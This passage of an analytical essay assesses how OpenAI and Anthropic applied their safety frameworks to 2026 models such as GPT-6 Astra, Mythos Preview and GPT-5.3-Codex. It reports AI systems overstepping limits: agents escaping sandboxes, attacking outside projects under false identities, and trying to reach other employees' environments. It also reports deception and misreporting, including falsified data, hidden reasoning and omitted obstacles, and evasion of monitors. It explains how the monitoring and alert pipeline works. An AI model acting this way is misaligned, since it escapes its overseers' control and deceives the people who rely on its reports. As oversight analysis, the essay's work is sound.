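Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also reported a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, the test the agents were trying to pass when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now runs the whole test offline.

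Benchmarks of this sort show that Astra was much better than its predecessor, but the threshold concerns real, hardened systems, so OpenAI relied more on two long trials. Its security experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, then supervised without offering ideas. In the first trial, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used web browser and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

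These results are alarming but not conclusive under the first route to Critical. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described successful trials on one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. A developer could have made a respectable argument from this evidence for ruling the threshold out, but OpenAI chose the conclusion less favourable to itself.

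By then, though, OpenAI gave up fairly little by making the determination, because it had already prepared the safeguards and announced that they were good enough. If it had made the same determination on 7 August, the halt clause would have applied while Astra's safeguards were still unfinished. OpenAI needed time for the longer trials, and nothing it has published suggests that it delayed the determination to avoid a halt. But a developer that controls the date of its determination also controls when the pause trigger applies, and OpenAI made this one four days after restarting its largest run.

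### The safeguards

OpenAI wanted its safeguards to address two dangers: people using Astra to attack hardened systems, and Astra carrying out an attack nobody had asked for. The second can happen before release, so some safeguards applied during development.

The internal monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect the activity inside the model at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent can do a lot in an hour, though that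 is quick for a human investigation. OpenAI also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before it used them internally as coding agents, and it restricted that use at first.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get past its training, compared with 59% for Sol. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the improvement was probably more than memorisation. Further classifiers check the conversation and can block an answer. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. The search found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks that would unlock prohibited behaviour without badly weakening the model, and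 none found one that met OpenAI's criteria.

With the standard release's access restrictions, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw is dangerous), compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for approved defenders. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explained that ordinary users could not simply ask the model to attack hardened systems. The remaining risk is that someone finds a way past the refusals. An attacker may need only one working exploit, whereas in its argument for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assumed that an amateur weapon-maker would need dangerous help for weeks or months.

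The evidence about Astra acting on its own is more mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, placing a tempting security weakness next to each one. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to exploit the weakness in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed, with simulated tools, 54,218 tasks that staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

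The UK AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. It simulated hacking tests in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked external open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by submitting malicious code under a false identity. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. These attacks resemble the behaviour behind the July incident, but Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much that affected what it did.

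Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning included remarks that it was being evaluated in 41% of the samples in Apollo's tests at one setting and 51% at another. Because of this, and because it had only three days to test the model, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

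OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol, which made monitoring less reliable for catching what the tests missed. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In one comparison of reasoning of similar length, it followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. OpenAI argued that the model's alignment was the main protection and monitoring an additional one. But by its own account, the evidence for that alignment came largely from tests that the model could often recognise.

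### Did OpenAI publish a Critical standard?

The closest OpenAI came to publishing a standard before release was in its post of 1 September. Under a heading about the safeguards "required for critical capabilities", it wrote that they must "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. OpenAI stated these aims without specifying a level of performance. It also published them four days after the large run restarted, so they cannot have been the published standard that allowed the run to resume.

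OpenAI had described stricter security requirements on 18 August, including stronger isolation and a design meant to prevent any single security failure from giving a model internet access. It did not call these requirements a Critical standard, and it was still putting them into practice. It may have written a much fuller standard internally.

OpenAI also had not published a revised framework when it made the determination. Its 1 September post still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the announcement of the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which contains early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI wrote there that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

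On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's precautions from training to deployment, some of them more specific than anything in its Preparedness Framework. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A Critical standard could well contain requirements like these, but OpenAI announced them 11 weeks after Astra's release. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework or a separate Critical standard.

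### Strict and lenient readings of the halt

How well OpenAI complied depends mainly on what "halt further development" and "specified" mean.

| Reading | What OpenAI had to do | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Stop all development until it had published a Critical standard | No |
| Intermediate | Stop developing Astra until it had specified a Critical standard, if only internally | Unclear, because outsiders cannot see the internal standard or its date |
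| Lenient | Continue only the work whose safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk | Probably, if OpenAI judged the safeguards correctly |

On the strict reading, OpenAI failed from 7 August if the duty began when it could not rule out the threshold, and from 1 September if the duty began with the formal determination. It let some Astra training continue, restarted the largest run and released the model, all without a published standard. Anyone can check compliance under this reading, but it adds two words that are not in the clause, "all" and "published", and would have required OpenAI to stop work on models that posed no comparable danger.

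The lenient reading fits what OpenAI did, and section 4.2 supports it. But if OpenAI could continue whenever it judged the safeguards adequate, the instruction to halt would add nothing to the ordinary requirement for safeguards. OpenAI included that instruction for the Critical level but not for the High level, and presumably meant the difference to matter.

On the intermediate reading, which fits both passages, OpenAI should stop, work out what protection a Critical model needs, put it in place and then continue. If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI would have to argue that it had already specified the Critical controls by that day, because it let compliant work continue from the start. That is possible, as it had some written requirements by then, but on 18 August it still described the development of its security requirements as recent and unfinished. If the duty began only on 1 September,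 the controls may well have existed already, in which case the halt would have ended immediately.

OpenAI does better when judged by the clause's purpose. In the framework, it worried that a Critical model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. During development, the danger is that the model escapes or someone steals it. OpenAI addressed that danger fairly directly by stopping the workloads that lacked adequate isolation and monitoring while letting properly secured ones continue. A complete halt would also have delayed the testing that established what Astra could do.

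The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI had to trust its own judgement about containment soon after that judgement had failed. In July, its agents escaped from an isolated environment that it had "tested and validated", through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. Astra was better at finding such flaws than any model OpenAI had assessed before. It beat 10 of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, although OpenAI pointed out that other layers of protection surround the software in that test. The case for stopping everything is strongest for a model like this, because the developer cannot list in advance the weaknesses it might exploit.

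OpenAI also compares less favourably with what people had been led to expect. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not do so. Most readers of the clause itself would have expected a clear stop. Expectations had already softened by the time of the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework's table calls for a halt rather than a slowdown.

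In its posts from 7 August to 1 September, OpenAI presented the release as compliance with the framework. It did not invoke the framework's escape clause or cite competitors to justify the release. The framework is therefore a fair basis for judging it.

### When releasing a model with safeguards honours a pause trigger

A pause with an exit condition is meant to end, so a developer can finish and release the model and still have honoured the trigger, provided it has actually met the condition. If it didn't have to meet the condition, a developer could avoid any pause by adding whatever safeguards it had ready and declaring them sufficient.

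For the safeguards to count, the developer needs to decide before it sees the results how good they must be. Under section 4.1 of its framework, OpenAI is already supposed to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it. The company may have done this in the internal Safeguards Report on Astra, of which it published only a summary. But when it announced that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, it did not say what score would have been too low. Readers could tell that Astra was safer than Sol on this test, but not whether it was safe enough, because Sol was less capable and OpenAI had assessed it only at the High level.

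OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and published a provisional threshold for each of its new tests of Critical biological capability, though it admitted that the thresholds were hard to set. It could do the same for safeguards, for example by stating the longest acceptable delay before a monitor stops an attack, or the number of hours an expert must search without finding a serious jailbreak. Such figures would be somewhat arbitrary at first, but a developer that had published them could not relax them in the week of a launch without others being able to notice.

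The tests should then be hard enough that the safeguards could fail. The testing by the four outside companies comes closest to this. They could see how each layer of protection responded, which ordinary attackers cannot, and OpenAI had criteria for what counted as a serious jailbreak. The alignment tests are less convincing because, as Apollo noted, a model that often recognises a test may pass it without being safe in ordinary use. A good score on these tests should therefore count for less than a bad one.

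Someone must also be able to refuse the release. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise against a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The full board can reverse a decision. This is an effective check if the board's safety committee, which can demand reports from the leadership, learns enough in time. OpenAI reported that the advisory group and the leadership had both considered Astra's safeguards, but not whether the group had ever asked for a delay or stronger measures. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, so it was evidently able to refuse a release on safety grounds.

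In its guidelines of 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, whether or not the model has reached a threshold. This would move part of this decision earlier. As a binding rule, it would be stricter than the Critical clause in one important way, because a developer could no longer postpone the obligation by putting off deciding whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI has so far offered the proposal as early guidance, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

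## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra: limited release and cancelled release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra once it judged its safeguards sufficient, but in two other cases in 2026 a developer built a model and kept it from ordinary customers. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, and OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A withholding trigger is supposed to produce decisions like these, but Anthropic said its policy had not required the restriction, and OpenAI said only that its model had not met the company's safety standard.

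### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit software flaws so well. The company wanted defenders to fix important software before other models with the same ability became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners for this work. They are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

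The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, such as scanning their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay. The partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Partners could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in software, but Anthropic's own use was much broader, and it could also use the model to help build its next ones. Its staff had worked with an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first the company had required before wide internal use. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critique posted on a forum, quotes Anthropic's description of the model as "widely deployed within Anthropic" for research, model training, security and safeguards, often as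 an autonomous agent.

| Date in 2026 | Model and users | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Mythos Preview: Anthropic's staff | None |
| Some weeks before 7 April | Mythos Preview: many of the partners | Not published |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: all Glasswing participants | $25/$125, once the credits ran out |
| 9 June | Fable 5: general public; Mythos 5: vetted partners | $10/$50 |
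| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and other models: security teams, through three tiers of access | Not given in the announcement |
| November | Mythos 5.2: vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | From $8/$40 |

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model under different safeguards. In Fable 5, Anthropic blocks answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic also extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

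### A restriction the policy did not require

In a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's four thresholds support this. They covered known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking, which was the main reason for the restriction. Anthropic also wrote that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

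Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" of the novel-weapons threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to dangerous groups. It rejected that reading because the threshold was meant for a much larger change in what such groups could do, and said it would probably revise the wording. Even under the literal reading, Anthropic would not have had to withhold the model, because by then its policy no longer banned the release of models that met the threshold.

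Readers disagreed about what the footnote implied. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* set out two interpretations. The pessimistic one was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. The other was that the model posed a specific danger, which Anthropic had handled with a specific restriction. The second is closer to what Anthropic did, but the policy still fell short, because Anthropic's main safety document contained no rule about the danger that the company considered serious enough to keep its best model off the market.

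Voluntary withholding cannot literally honour a trigger, because there is no requirement to comply with. It does show that the developer will sometimes give up sales for safety, which helps predict its behaviour. It is much weaker evidence of whether the developer would follow a written rule when doing so was against its interests.

The same conduct could count as compliance at another company. If OpenAI had built Mythos Preview and limited it to vetted defenders, it could have said it was following its rule for High cyber capability, because its framework accepts trusted access as a possible safeguard.

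A voluntary restriction also has no binding condition for ending it. In April, Anthropic said that wider release of such models depended on progress with safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Outsiders could compare this with the explanation for Fable 5 in June, and the two match. However, Anthropic had not said how effective the safeguards must be, so it could decide when they were good enough.

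### Whether partner access was deployment

When Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those it had already assessed, version 3.0 of its policy required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed its risk assessment. It published that discussion for Mythos Preview on 7 April, when many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion was late. The policy did not define public deployment, but Anthropic appeared to treat the April launch as one, although only about 50 organisations had access. The post argues that if their access counted, earlier access for some of the same organisations should have counted too.

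Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview leaves it unclear whether the model counts as released. In one passage the company wrote that it had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners", and in a footnote two pages later that "the model has not been released".

The partners with early access to Mythos Preview were making ordinary use of a product, even if they were also reporting what they found. Anthropic could reply that the access was testing, and its risk update described the arrangement as a "limited research access program". Developers routinely give unreleased models to outside evaluators, and few people would call that deployment. But evaluators study a model to learn how it behaves, whereas these partners were using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software that much of the world depends on.

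Selected access is therefore best treated as deployment, though not as general release. Vetting the partners guards against misuse, but not against a model that behaves badly on its own. As the forum post points out, the launch partners were close to the worst places to put a misaligned model, because a compromise at a large cloud or operating-system company could spread widely.

The policy also required Anthropic to publish a similar discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published 42 days after internal use began, but the 30 days ran from the determination, and the policy set no deadline for making it. The company judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether that was a significant additional risk is debatable, and the post leaves the question open.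 It describes the missed deadlines, if they were missed, as minor in themselves, and raises a greater concern that Anthropic may be unable to follow its own checklist.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch, OpenAI confirmed it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

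Jain named two problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and on another of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) described the first problem as a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. The model had become more persistent, which helps it finish difficult work but makes it more likely to push past a restriction.

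The press disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. A bet on whether OpenAI would "cancel" a model in 2026 could have been settled either way using reports from the same day.

It is also unclear who made the decision, although Beaumont attributed it to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and Jain explained it publicly. If OpenAI followed its framework, the leadership accepted the Safety Advisory Group's advice against a launch, which would be good evidence that the group has influence. If a product team withdrew the model before the group met, the case would provide no evidence about the group's influence.

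OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on obeying restrictions and avoiding deception, so outsiders knew roughly what the company measured. But the framework sets thresholds only for dangerous capabilities, not a maximum rate of deception or unauthorised action. As far as outsiders can tell, then, the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was internal.

The framework may still have been relevant. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so GPT-6.1 Astra probably belonged at that level too. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from a Critical model, and OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra's alignment as the main protection against harmful actions by the model. A successor that deceived people more often and ignored limits more readily would have weakened that protection. OpenAI could therefore have argued that its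 withholding trigger required it to shelve the model. Its public explanation did not rely on that argument, so this is at most a plausible case of compliance.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had rolled out GPT-6 Astra internally weeks before its launch, so GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, may well have been in use by late September. Ray reported Jain as saying that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe internally as well as after release, but this does not establish that internal use had stopped. By then OpenAI required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed that evaluation, or it may have passed and then missed a higher standard for release.

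### An internal model outside any release rule

OpenAI had already found that a model can cause trouble without being released. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and some staff were using it under monitoring. It repeatedly looked for ways around restrictions that earlier models would have accepted. In one case it escaped its isolated test environment and posted its work on a public website, despite instructions to report only on an internal channel.

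OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that evaluates a whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

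The pause seems to have been a sound response, and OpenAI disclosed more about it than most companies would. The evidence for ending it was weaker. OpenAI replayed only a small set of situations, and one of the misses it classed as low-severity was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments. It also had not published in advance what the safeguards needed to achieve.

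A rule that only forbade release would not have required any of this. OpenAI could have left the model running unchanged and still complied, because no customer had access, even though the model had already acted on the outside world. OpenAI's actual framework also covers large-scale internal deployment at High cyber capability and development at the Critical level. Neither provision covers limited internal use of a model below Critical, and OpenAI did not cite the framework when it explained the pause.

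Restricting a model to internal use is a poor substitute for withholding it when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, because staff may give it more computing power, more access to valuable systems and fewer safeguards than any customer would get. A trigger could address this by applying from the first time a model works with real tools or credentials, whoever is using it.

Both companies have started checking models before wide internal use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review, and OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation with GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Such checks can still miss things. Anthropic approved Mythos Preview for internal use and later wrote that it had found problems in its safety processes after staff had been using the model.

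### When a close successor ships

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was available the same day to developers and to subscribers on several ChatGPT plans (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

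The short gap does not mean that the withholding was a pretence. A developer that holds back a model because of a fault should try to fix it, and sometimes that will take only a few weeks. Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that misreports its work in more than 5% of tasks. A developer shelves a model that does so in 8%, trains it further and releases it under a new name. The developer has honoured the rule if the renamed model's rate is 4% and broken it if the rate is 7.9%, however long the gap was.

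OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to exceed its authority and failed to report accurately on its own work. The evidence that OpenAI fixed these faults in GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests that OpenAI had largely fixed the first fault. But in two tests GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, which resembles the second fault. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent that substantially reduce these omissions.

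Given these results, OpenAI cannot have required a new model to match its predecessor on every alignment test, because GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed. It must have weighed the results together, tolerated small declines, or counted the added instructions as a sufficient remedy. Any of these could be reasonable. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests, along with the pass marks, to check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

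They would also need to know how the two models are related. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra from the shelved model, it withheld a version and then released a repaired one, which is better called a delay. If it trained a separate model, "cancellation" is the better word, because GPT-6.1 Astra is still unreleased and may never have met the condition for its release.

Mythos Preview is a somewhat easier case. Its public successor, Fable 5, was more capable than any model Anthropic had previously made generally available, so the company had put safeguards around the dangerous abilities rather than removing them. It had said in April that it needed to develop such safeguards. If a trigger had required adequate safeguards before general release, launching Fable 5 would have been compatible with it, provided the safeguards worked.

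### Safety reasons and commercial ones

A developer may keep a model from the public for commercial reasons. It may want to save money, since large models are expensive to run, or it may be short of computing capacity and prefer to sell the model to a few big customers. It may also have a better or cheaper model nearly ready. Claiming that a model is too dangerous to sell can also be good publicity.

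If a binding trigger forbids release, a company that withholds the model has literally complied whatever its motive, even if it only wanted to save electricity. Motive matters more when no rule applied, because the decision is then useful mainly as evidence about what the developer might do next time. A company that withheld a model because it lacked computing capacity will probably release the next dangerous one once it has enough chips.

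| Evidence | What to expect if safety was the reason | What to expect if capacity or price was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of access | Limits on what people may do with the model | Limits on how much they may use it |
| Changes before wider release | Better results in tests of safeguards | Lower running costs or new data centres |
| Two versions of one model | Only the version with fewer safeguards stays restricted | Both versions stay scarce |
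| Internal records from before the decision | Failed tests and objections from safety staff | Forecasts of demand, capacity and revenue |

The terms for Mythos Preview support the safety explanation, since a shortage of chips would give Anthropic no reason to forbid partners from using the model for work such as legal research. Anthropic was also willing to supply a lot of computing. At the later list price, $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens. But a company could supply that much to 50 organisations and still be unable to serve millions of people. The June release does not show which explanation is right, because by then Anthropic had stronger safeguards and was also charging 60% less than the April price, which suggests that this class of model had become cheaper to run.

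Mythos 5 is a clearer case, because limited capacity can hardly explain why Anthropic restricted it but not Fable 5. The two are the same model and Anthropic charged the same for both, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Commercial pressure may, however, have influenced when Anthropic ended the earlier restriction, since it had filed confidentially to sell shares just over a week before it launched Fable 5.

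Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much computing power. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff. If OpenAI had described the halt in sign-ups as part of a safety slowdown, outsiders would have struggled to disprove it.

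There was also a commercial case for skipping GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If the company already expected such a model in September, it had little to lose by dropping the one in between. It did release two smaller models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). That is consistent with either a fault specific to GPT-6.1 Astra or a shortage of computing capacity, because smaller models usually need less computing power to run.

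Safety concerns are still the more likely explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. Jain named particular tests that the model had done badly on, and a company looking for publicity would probably not have waited for a newspaper to break the story or admitted that its new model was more deceptive than the old one. Records of OpenAI's launch plans could strengthen this conclusion considerably. If they showed that the company had already reserved enough computing capacity for October and cancelled only after the alignment results arrived, a capacity shortage would be a poor explanation.

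Governments can also cause a limited release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. An observer who didn't know about the request could easily have attributed the restriction to OpenAI's own framework.

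## GPT-5.3-Codex: who decides whether a framework was followed

OpenAI never published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, so outsiders could not check its decision. In an earlier dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, the rule was public, but people still disagreed about what it required. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026, and it was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

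### The words at issue

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. The model was the first to reach the pass marks on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. Sam Altman was less cautious, and Fortune (2026) quoted him calling it "our first model that hits 'high'". The difference did not affect the dispute, because OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with High.

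Most of those safeguards address misuse by customers. The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions. A model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it, even while only OpenAI's staff were using it.

The argument depended on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm such as a major cyber attack. OpenAI refers to it, or to autonomy more generally, in several parts of the framework.

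| Part of the framework | What OpenAI wrote | Whose reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required for High cyber capability | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
| Description of the risk, in the same row | Models that could bypass OpenAI's controls are a danger "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
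| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Mainly the critics', although the whole entry is about autonomy |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Lack of autonomy is one of five claims that can show the safeguards are sufficient | The critics' |

OpenAI wrote in a system card note that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. A spokesperson said that proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this view (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording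 "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The text supports the critics. OpenAI's best argument is that the description of the risk explains why the safeguards exist, so they should apply only when that risk is present. That is plausibly what OpenAI intended, but the requirement contains no such condition. The appendix is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reading, because it lists lack of autonomy as a way of satisfying the safeguards. OpenAI would have had no reason to list it if models without autonomy were already exempt.

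On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have released the model, but it would have had to write a safeguards report using evaluations to argue that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI read the framework as requiring no report. In practice, the dispute was therefore about how much evidence OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI had little evidence that the model lacked autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

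Other results in the system card were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios and failed OpenAI's hardest test of evading defences. A careful assessor could have concluded that the model probably lacked the necessary autonomy, but could hardly have ruled it out.

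OpenAI also used different burdens of proof for hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. If OpenAI had applied the hacking standard to autonomy too, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI did have some protection in place, having monitored internal use of its coding models for five months. It believed the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring examined actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI conceded that this was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tasks, up from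 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

OpenAI probably failed to do what the wording of its framework promised. Its conduct fits the framework's purpose better, because a model that really cannot act alone for long is much less likely to escape or sabotage research.

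### Reinterpreting a rule instead of changing it

A developer that amends its framework has to publish a new version, which readers can compare with the old one. If it instead keeps the text and says the words always meant something else, the new meaning also applies to its past conduct, so it never has to admit to a breach.

Some reinterpretations are fair, because nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule. Anthropic gained little when it rejected a literal reading of its novel-weapons threshold for Mythos Preview. OpenAI had more at stake, since the literal reading would have required work it had not finished. OpenAI also published its interpretation on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it beforehand.

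OpenAI promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework, but it does not seem to have published one. The same question arose for other models, because OpenAI also applied its safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.4 Thinking. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment. By September, OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them as coding agents, which is closer to what its critics had wanted in February.

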